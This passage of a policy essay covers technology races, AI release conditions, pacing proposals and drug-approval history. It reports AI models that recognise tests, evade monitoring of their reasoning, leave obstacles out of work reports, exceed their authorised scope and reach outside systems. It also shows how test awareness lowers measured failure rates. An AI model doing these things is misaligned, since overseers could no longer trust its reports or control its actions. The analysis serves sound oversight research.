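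The laggard's capability also matters. If the crude version had only a 2 per cent chance of winning, deploying would mean a loss of about 63, and even the hostile laggard would wait. The dangerous rival is therefore desperate and just capable enough to have a chance. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the shared risk may fall. Between less hostile states, catching up has the opposite effect, because a laggard that would have waited now has something worth deploying.

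Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose we set the harm from losing at 40 and keep the chance of winning at 20 per cent. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, the laggard waits rather than deploy the crude version, so the risk is zero. If researchers cut the chance of disaster to 10 per cent, the laggard deploys, and the risk rises to 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the laggard still deploys, but the risk is only 1 per cent. Partial safety work is therefore most likely to backfire where states are holding back because a technology is too dangerous, and it helps where they are already deploying it. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in this model, which makes it a safer aim than trying to help one side.

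Openness about capabilities can also make a race either safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but may sacrifice a great deal of safety to win when they learn that they are close. On balance, public information makes races safer than secrecy does, except where a small lead almost decides the outcome.

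These models leave out much of politics, including verifiable treaties. They also assume that each state knows the odds of disaster. A government that underestimates those odds will deploy sooner than these models predict.

### The unilateralist's curse

The order can fail even among people who trust each other and want the same thing. In the earlier example, each of twenty groups might wrongly judge a hazard acceptable, so the decision in effect fell to the most optimistic group. Sandberg, Bostrom and Thomas Douglas named this the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016.

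Imagine a project that would do 10 units of net harm. Each group that could carry it out estimates its value honestly but is typically off by about 10 units either way (the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10). A group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

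If the five groups share their estimates and follow the average, the chance of a mistake falls from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent. If they only take a majority vote, it falls to about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the groups' errors are independent, so groups that have read the same mistaken paper will gain much less from either method.

By the same arithmetic, a safeguard is more likely to be built when several funders can each decide independently to back it. If a project would do 10 units of good, each funder has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly turning it down. With five independent funders, the chance that all of them refuse is about 1 in 10,000. If the project needed unanimous approval, it would go ahead 42 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to require wide agreement for hazardous projects and to let anyone willing to pay for a safeguard go ahead.

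People may disagree about which rule applies. In 2018 a Canadian team published how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. The researchers presented the virus as a possible basis for a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics saw instructions that could help somebody make smallpox. A group that overestimates the value of its own safeguard will also think it needs nobody's permission. When independent experts disagree sharply about whether something is a safeguard, the stricter rule is usually better, at least if the harm would be irreversible.

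### When incumbents call for safety

Requiring agreement gives power to whoever can withhold it, including companies that want to keep competitors out. Sandberg notes that established industries have often tried to stop new products in the name of the public interest. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. In the United States, the music and film industries backed bills against several recording technologies, including video recorders. Critics now suspect that large AI companies ask for regulation for similar reasons.

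The suspicion is reasonable, but a company's motive doesn't show whether the hazard is real. DuPont, a leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons, came to support international limits on them in the 1980s, when it could expect to sell the replacements, and the limits were still right. Sandberg observes that strong interest groups tend to drive attempts at control, and that without such groups technologies often develop until they are hard to stop. Rejecting every restriction that benefits some company would therefore mean rejecting many good ones.

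It is useful to judge a safety rule by what it does. Several American states once required sellers to dye margarine pink, which could not have made it safer to eat. A safety rule should reduce a harm that its supporters can describe, and it should apply to the incumbent's own products. It should also include a test that a newcomer could pass and that someone other than the incumbent judges.

Even a well-designed rule can favour large companies if compliance has a fixed cost. An inspection that costs 1 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that brings in 1 billion, but 50 per cent from one that brings in 2 million. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by exempting products that are too weak to be dangerous, or by paying for the inspections. They should be wary of exempting companies just because they are small, since a small laboratory can release a pathogen as easily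 as a large one.

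## Setting release conditions for advanced AI

The same AI model can help a hospital write letters, a programmer repair a flaw in a web browser, and a criminal exploit that flaw. Like encryption, the model needs to be sorted by use, which its developer can do by setting release conditions on capabilities, users or scale. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for attack software, allow those requests only from people whose identity and purpose it has checked, or limit how many copies run and how much they may do unsupervised.

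Suppose a model's ordinary uses bring 100 units of benefit. People who use it to find and repair software flaws add another 20, while people who use it to find and exploit them do 60 units of harm. Unrestricted release then has a net benefit of 60. If the model refuses all advanced security requests, and this prevents nine-tenths of the harm, the net benefit is 94. If the developer also exempts trusted researchers who do three-quarters of the repairs, it rises to 109. The exemption stops being worthwhile if attackers who gain access through it do more than 15 units of additional harm.

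OpenAI faced this trade-off when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default limits on riskier security requests. It acknowledged that the tighter limits obstruct some legitimate research and make the model less useful than the earlier GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

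Release conditions should depend on a model's capabilities, not its size or price. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a cheap model that OpenAI released in October. It costs a tenth as much as GPT-6 Astra for the same amount of text, but OpenAI says it meets the same cybersecurity threshold that Astra had reached about eight weeks earlier. A rule that covered only the most expensive models would have missed it.

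A model can also cause harm before release, because developers use their own models internally, including to help build the next ones. Some conditions therefore have to apply to development as well as deployment.

### The safety tax

The *safety tax* is the extra money, computing power, time or lost sales involved in building a system safely instead of building an equally capable one as cheaply as possible. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats it as changing with capability, so a low tax today is little evidence of a low tax later.

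The tax is small for a chatbot that sometimes insults its users, and fixing the fault probably pays for itself. The tax could be larger for a system that can do its own research and notice when people are testing it, because developers might need slow and unfamiliar methods. It could fall again for even more capable systems, because they could do much of the safety work. Nobody knows whether the tax rises and then falls in this way. It might keep rising if each new system is harder to check than the last.

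In a race, the longest delay that safety work adds to any one model can matter more than the average delay. Suppose each new model takes ten months to build and the leading developer is three months ahead. If safety work adds 10 per cent to the build time, the leader loses one month and stays in front. If it adds 50 per cent, the leader loses five months and falls two months behind a rival that skips the safety work.

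In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new position is easier for a company to keep, but it offers the least protection when developers are closely matched, which is also when they are most tempted to skimp on safeguards.

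Research done before the peak can lower it. In the example, reducing the extra time from 50 to 20 per cent would cut the delay to two months, which the leader could accept. A law requiring every developer to take the extra time would also work, since none would lose ground to a domestic rival by doing so.

### Which uses of AI arrive first

How well people cope with the peak may depend on what AI has already done for them. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, compares three paths. In the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. In the second, AI first speeds up the economy and most research. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability, but many lose their jobs and a few become extremely rich. In the third,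 AI first improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so they understand their situation better when stronger systems appear.

Each path requires different preparations. If self-improvement comes first, Forethought recommends preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. If the economy changes first, people will need legal and technical rules for AI agents. If AI changes decision-making first, people will need ways to measure how trustworthy AI tools are, because a system that millions consult could mislead them. AI that improves decision-making is therefore safeguard-dependent too.

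Forethought thinks people may be able to change the order in which uses of AI arrive by investing in some of them and speeding up their adoption. It also thinks earlier changes are easier to predict, and that more people and more AI labour will work on later ones. But a stronger model is likely to be better at both forecasting and AI research, so improving the model brings both uses closer. People have more control over the products and institutions they build around the model.

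Developments since then have made the favourable orders look less likely. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. He runs Anthropic and has commercial reasons to describe its technology as powerful, but he was arguing for a slowdown.

AI may also speed up capability research before safety research, because capability research usually has quick numerical scores, while safety researchers often have to argue about what counts as success. If capability research went ten times faster for a year, it would make ten years of progress at the old rate, while safety research at its old pace would make only one. Giving safety researchers the newest models first would help correct this imbalance.

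### Four ways to pace a developer

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for slowing the American companies with the most advanced models. One is a temporary pause on improving capabilities, with all computing power serving customers. Another is to reserve minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. A third is to let companies use only older models for AI research, for example with a nine-month lag. This would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research or shape its successor to suit itself.

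The fourth option limits risk, for example to less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, and outside assessors judge whether each company meets the limit. The AI Futures Project considers this the best guess at an ideal system, but warns that it needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out competently. Nobody can observe such a probability, whereas the other three options restrict activities that an inspector could at least try to observe.

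### A monthly ceiling with a deadline

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both to limit the risk of catastrophe and not to delay AI for too long. His *ceiling* caps the chance of catastrophe each month. His *deadline* lets regulation delay each level of capability by at most 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival country catch up.

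The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. If *F* is capability, *v* the speed at which it rises and *S* the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × exp(−*S*)

*h* is the state hazard of operating a model, and *k* is the step hazard of advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, *S*, lowers both by the same proportion, and adding about 0.69 to *S* halves them.

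Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. This is a rate, so it can exceed 1, and it implies about a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if companies put all their computing power into safety, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months.

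The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. Research could therefore be less productive than assumed and still finish in time, as long as its productivity is at least 57% (17.2 / 30) of the assumed level. Below that, no rule can satisfy both promises.

Reaching 0.57 is not enough by itself, because a company that puts all its computing power into safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that reaches 0.57 and still produces the model. For the first 12 months, companies put all their computing power into safety research. Development at the original pace would have used half of their initial computing power, but that power quadruples during the year, so the same pace then uses only one eighth. Companies then follow the original schedule a year late and use the other seven-eighths for safety.

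This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed with the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two, because they get no service until month 30. Few private companies could survive that delay without public support, so the result is better evidence that the policy is technically possible than that anyone would adopt it.

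| Lowest productivity the regulator has to allow for | Can it keep both promises? | Services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, after 12 months of safety research | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, after 7.5 months of safety research | 4.1% | 8% |

Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even if it did not speed up the research. A regulator that could rule out productivity below 1 could cut the lost services by more than two-thirds.

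### Why a ceiling can raise the total risk

A monthly ceiling on hazard doesn't limit the number of hazardous months, so it can raise the total risk. Suppose an advance in capability has a total step hazard of 0.2, and the models along the way have a state hazard of 0.03 a month. If a company makes the advance in three months, the monthly hazard is about 0.097 and the total risk is 25 per cent. To stay within a ceiling of 0.05, the company has to spread the advance over at least ten months. Over ten months, the total risk rises to 39 per cent, because the step hazard is the same and the state hazard lasts more than three times as long.

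The result changes if safety research halves both hazards before the advance begins. The company can then take three months without breaching the ceiling, and the total risk is about 13 per cent. The ceiling helps if it makes companies do this research, but it does harm if the research doesn't work.

In Gan's scenario, a company that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. His version of the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A limit on the total hazard would cap the risk directly, but it would have the same problem with the deadline.

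Gan also tested versions of the four pacing options under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. For the pause, he gave the computing power freed from capability research to safety research instead of to customers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of catastrophe compared with full speed.

| Rule | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with more safety research | 68 lower | 21 lower |
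| Minimum shares of computing power | 71 lower | 15 lower |
| Older models for AI research | 36 lower | 12 higher |
| Monthly ceiling | 74 lower | 24 higher |

The more reliable rules put computing power into safety early. The ceiling and the lag tend to slow development late, when the models in use are already dangerous. But if safety research achieves nothing, even minimum shares raise the risk, by about 5 points in his main scenario.

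Timing matters for the same reason. At full speed, three-quarters of the risk comes in the last three months. A year-long pause at the beginning, with the extra safety research, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, whereas one that starts after about month 17 increases it. Bostrom argues for a short pause once the capability exists, assuming that safety work becomes much more productive at that point. When Gan assumes that productivity triples by the end and half of early safety knowledge doesn't carry over, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9. Waiting until then instead of pausing at once still lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

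### How much depends on judgement

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, which judged that strict regulation might cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. He treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 per cent of later hazard. If the group had said 55 per cent instead of 40, and his hazards stayed the same, the same calculation would make research only about 56 per cent as productive, which is slightly too low for the regulator to keep both promises.

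Many people also put the risk far below 75 per cent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower estimate doesn't alter his productivity limits, because he would tighten the ceiling in proportion. But a regulator would probably fix the ceiling first. With a full-speed risk of 5 per cent, the hazard would peak at about 0.044 a month, below the original ceiling of 0.049. Two assessors with different risk estimates could therefore apply the same rule to the same company, and one would order it to slow down while the other let it continue.

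The model also assumes that lessons from early systems keep protecting people from later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, the constructed policy needs higher productivity than assumed. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, and that they can learn far more from today's. If he is right, the knowledge carries over better now, but nobody knows how much of it will apply to a much stronger system.

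### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Developers have mostly tied their safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. According to Help Net Security, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

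The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. Further development should stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which is a weaker condition than having shown that they work. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, is dated two days later. The tests covered whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, or communicates with other AI agents when it should not. Outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, ran some of them.

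Thresholds of this kind are easier to verify than estimates of catastrophe, because people can check whether an exploit works. Infobae reports that in one internal OpenAI test, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate outside evaluation, no model solved the 15 hardest challenges.

How a model will behave when nobody is watching is harder to test. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released publicly at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI added a central system, called Control Room, that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning.

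This weakens the evidence from the tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2 per cent of tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 1 per cent, and if it recognises nine-tenths, the rate is 0.2 per cent. Mowshowitz therefore reads similar test scores for a newer model as a sign that behaviour is getting worse. This may be too pessimistic for any particular pair of models, but a release condition should require a check for this effect before a falling failure rate counts as progress.

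### Giving defenders a head start

Another condition is that defenders get a model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it before any general release. The same skill can be used to attack or to defend, so whether the safeguard comes before the hazard depends on who gets access first.

Suppose a model could find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each week. After twelve weeks, about 280 are left. The risk of a break-in falls proportionally less, because an attacker needs only one flaw. If a company's software contains 20 of the 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding and using each one, the chance of a break-in falls from 88 to about 45 per cent over the twelve weeks.

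Repairs also have to reach the people who use the software. OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra used browser flaws that became public between June and August, so anyone slow to install updates could still be vulnerable to similar attacks. The head start from early access ends when another developer releases a comparable model without the same restrictions. A release condition based on how many important systems have received the repairs may therefore be more useful than a fixed period of early access.

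### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI announced in late September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI gave up nearly two months of sales to competitors by holding the model back.

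GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but was more likely to omit obstacles it had met from reports on its work. This was similar to one of the faults that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may well have been better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but an outsider would need a stated pass mark and results for both models to know whether it had met the condition that the earlier one failed.

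OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents in which models under test had reached outside systems. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. This condition was clearer because the safeguard addressed one way the models could cause harm and someone could check that it was in place.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic will judge its own progress and extend the delay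 if it is not satisfied by January.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, six weeks of ordinary research would remove about 11 per cent of later hazard, and six weeks with all computing power devoted to it would remove about 28 per cent. Either would be useful, but a single company's delay does not lower the hazard from its competitors' models unless it shares what it learns.

### Amodei's proposed law

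Amodei's requests to government grew over the year. In June, he wanted mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and pace, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

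NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a proposal for checkpoints, which are release conditions rather than pauses of fixed length. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing further or deploying it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, companies would have to assess risks before training a model and using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies or authorised outsiders could block models that posed an unacceptable risk, and regulators could block companies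 from training or deploying models beyond certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. However fast the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four new generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26, so it gives testers some time but does much less to restrain a very fast cycle. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag would be far stricter.

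The wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement, and older models can continue the research in the meantime. The best feature of Anthropic's version may be that it exempts safety work, so safety researchers can use a new model two weeks before capability researchers can. This is a small example of differential development within one company.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. This would give companies a reason to look for hazards that the official tests miss.

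### Supporters and opponents

The proposal had support within the industry before Amodei published it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

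A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. UA.News presents this as a different approach because it would limit the level of capability more than the speed of reaching it. Such a limit would require a way to measure capability. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had also suggested tracking *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next pieces of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies would have to use the same test text, and later training can make a model much more dangerous without improving its score.

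Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would let those companies keep out competitors. Published criteria and a right of appeal would partly answer the first concern, and exempting weaker models would help with the second.

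The same account reports that Google had released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, so Anthropic and OpenAI could delay their models without slowing the industry much. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary delays, and it supports the case for a law.

Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but calls the safety standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". He thinks a company that races towards superintelligence to set a good example also encourages everyone else to race. Some researchers would prefer an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely, and accept that people would lose some benefits of AI as a result. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable,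 though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

The disagreement is largely about which class superintelligence belongs to. Amodei treats it as safeguard-dependent, and treats the safeguards as something careful companies can build within a few years. Someone who doubts that any foreseeable safeguard would work should treat it as a nearly pure hazard for now, which would make a 90-day wait irrelevant.

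### Whether a slower leader would lose its lead

Much of the opposition to pacing comes from the fear that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Learning from American work therefore shortens their lag by about seven months, and they lose some of that advantage when American developers slow down.

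The effect depends on what the leader delays. If American companies build new models at the same speed but hold each one back for another six months, Chinese companies must learn from models that are six months older. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or widen, although it would look smaller to the public. Theft of models or methods would reduce this effect.

Restricting computing power or automated research slows the leader directly and so uses up part of its lead, though perhaps less than people expect. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a company that gives up half of its research computing power still works at 71 per cent of its old speed. Over a year, it loses about three and a half months of progress. At that rate, the American lead would last almost two years even if Chinese progress did not slow at all.

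The two kinds of delay also protect against different harms. Delaying the release of a finished model keeps it away from criminals and gives defenders time, but its developer can still use it internally to build a stronger one. A release delay therefore does little to stop a company from losing control of its own systems. Preventing that requires conditions on how companies train and use models before release.

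## Checking past decisions for deployment too early and delay too long

People can deploy a technology before they have dealt with a serious hazard, or hold it back when using it would have done more good than harm. An auditor should check past decisions for both errors, because the people who decided probably felt much more pressure to avoid one than the other.

Investigators can often identify the victims of a deployed product. A doctor can examine an injured patient, and a court can ask which company made the pill. Victims of delay are usually impossible to identify, because nobody knows which of the people who died of a disease would have taken the drug and recovered if it had been available.

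Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year but has a 10 per cent chance of a side effect that would kill 3,000 patients before anyone noticed. Another year of testing would reveal the side effect. Waiting would save 300 lives on average but lose 1,000, so the regulator should approve the drug now. But if the public blames the regulator for every death from the drug and only one in five deaths from delay, the regulator will weigh 300 expected deaths it would be blamed for if it approves the drug against 200 if it waits, and will choose to wait.

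According to the National Academies, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that a fair comparison must consider how bad each error would be and how likely it is. Let *p* be the chance that a technology is dangerous, *H* the net harm of using it if it is dangerous, and *B* the net benefit of using it if it is safe. Holding it back is right when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*). If *H* is 20 times *B*, a 5 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify holding it back. Page concluded that a reasonable doubt about safety may justify restriction when the possible harm is many times the benefit.

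Reviewers should also judge a decision by what people could have known when they made it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects case studies of hazards that governments were slow to act on. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), the studies covered when the first plausible warning came, what people did with it, and the pros and cons of acting. Reviewers auditing a delay should also ask when good evidence of the benefit first appeared.

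### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Its main advantage over barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, was that an overdose rarely killed anyone. Some pregnant women took it for nausea. By 1960 doctors had reported nerve damage in long-term users, and in November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it that month. By the usual estimate, thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

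Before 1961 nobody had shown that thalidomide harmed a fetus, but researchers knew that some other drugs could, and some companies were already testing new drugs on pregnant animals. Within months of the drug's withdrawal, researchers reproduced the limb defects in rabbits. Rats and mice are much less sensitive, so a company that tested only those might have missed the danger. The safeguard therefore required tests on more than one species, which companies could have done with existing methods.

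Suppose six months of such tests would have led to 50 more deaths from overdoses of the older sedatives. If an injured baby counts the same as an overdose death, the tests were worth doing if they had more than a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing 10,000 injuries. Selling the drug without them was a clear error, even judged by what was known at the time.

From September 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide in the United States because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. She worried about nerve damage first and asked about pregnancy later, but she didn't need to foresee the exact harm to be right to wait. Her refusal didn't protect everyone, because the American company had given doctors samples to try on patients.

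In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules on contraception and pregnancy tests. Those safeguards and a more serious disease to treat made the drug worth using.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923 and benefited at once. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after making the compound at a refinery in New Jersey.

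Sales of leaded gasoline stopped in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee examined drivers and garage workers over a few months, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer use might reveal harm and called for more publicly funded research. The government didn't follow this advice, and for about four decades most of the research came from an industry-funded laboratory.

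Alcohol was an available substitute. Midgley himself had shown that it also prevented knocking, although engines needed much more of it and no company could control it with a patent. The committee could reasonably say that nobody had demonstrated harm to the public. But it was wrong to let sales resume based on a few months of evidence about adults, with nobody responsible for finding out what happened to children over decades.

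The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the lead had lowered the IQ of Americans then alive by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. The estimate depends on reconstructed childhood exposures and on how strongly lead affects intelligence, so it is far less certain than a count of injured babies.

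The refinery workers harmed by leaded petrol could be identified, but nobody can say which children lost those points. Most victims of leaded petrol are as hard to identify as the victims of a delayed drug, so an auditor who counts only identifiable people will miss some of the harm from early deployment as well as most of the harm from delay.

### How strict drug approval should be

Occasionally patients know that delay is harming them. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Four years later the agency adopted rules that let it approve drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow.

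For most diseases, researchers have to estimate the harm from delay indirectly. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the drug law passed after the thalidomide disaster had cut the number of new American drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the number had already begun to fall, and that it fell in other countries too. Even a correct count of the missing drugs would not show how many would have worked.

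A drug passes a trial if its apparent effect is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The usual threshold lets through 2.5 per cent of drugs that do nothing. Loosening the threshold means approving more useless drugs, and tightening it means rejecting more drugs that work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the threshold with the lowest expected harm for each disease, using American data on the burden of disease to weigh the two errors.

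The best threshold varied with the disease. In a working paper with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) put it at 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5 per cent. The threshold is the chance that a useless drug would pass, not the chance that a patient who takes an approved drug would come to harm.

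A simplified calculation shows why the answers differ so much. Let *α* be the chance that a trial passes a useless drug, *β* the chance that it rejects a working one, and *p* the share of candidate drugs that work. If approving a useless drug does *W* units of harm and rejecting a working one does *M*, the expected harm is

(1 − *p*) × *α* × *W* + *p* × *β* × *M*

In the table, half of the candidates work, and the trial would detect 90 per cent of those at the usual threshold.

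| Harm of rejecting a working drug, compared with approving a useless one | Best threshold | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as great | 18% | 1% |
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| One third | 2.5% | 10% |
| One fifth | 1.7% | 13% |

The usual threshold is best here only if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a working one. In the top row, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 18 per cent would reduce the expected harm by almost three-quarters.

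The answer also depends on what share of candidates work. If only one in ten does and the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold falls from 5 to about 1 per cent. Regulators therefore have to use what they knew before the trial. The FDA has drafted guidance on doing this in trials, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the draft's treatment of such knowledge as pre-study information rather than subjective belief.

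Lo argues in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017) that looser thresholds for the worst diseases would encourage companies to develop more drugs for them. But looser thresholds might also encourage companies to submit weaker candidates, which would lower *p* and make a looser threshold less suitable. The analysis is good evidence that the same threshold can't be right for every disease, but weaker evidence for any particular threshold.

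### Golden rice

Golden rice has added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within twelve months, according to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost at least 1.4 million life-years because Golden Rice was delayed for ten years from 2002. They counted years of healthy life lost to illness and blindness as well as to death, and gave less weight to later years. Without that discount, the loss is about 2 million life-years, or 204,000 a year. They used the pessimistic case from an earlier study, in which the rice would remove only about 9 per cent of the harm that vitamin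 A deficiency does in India.

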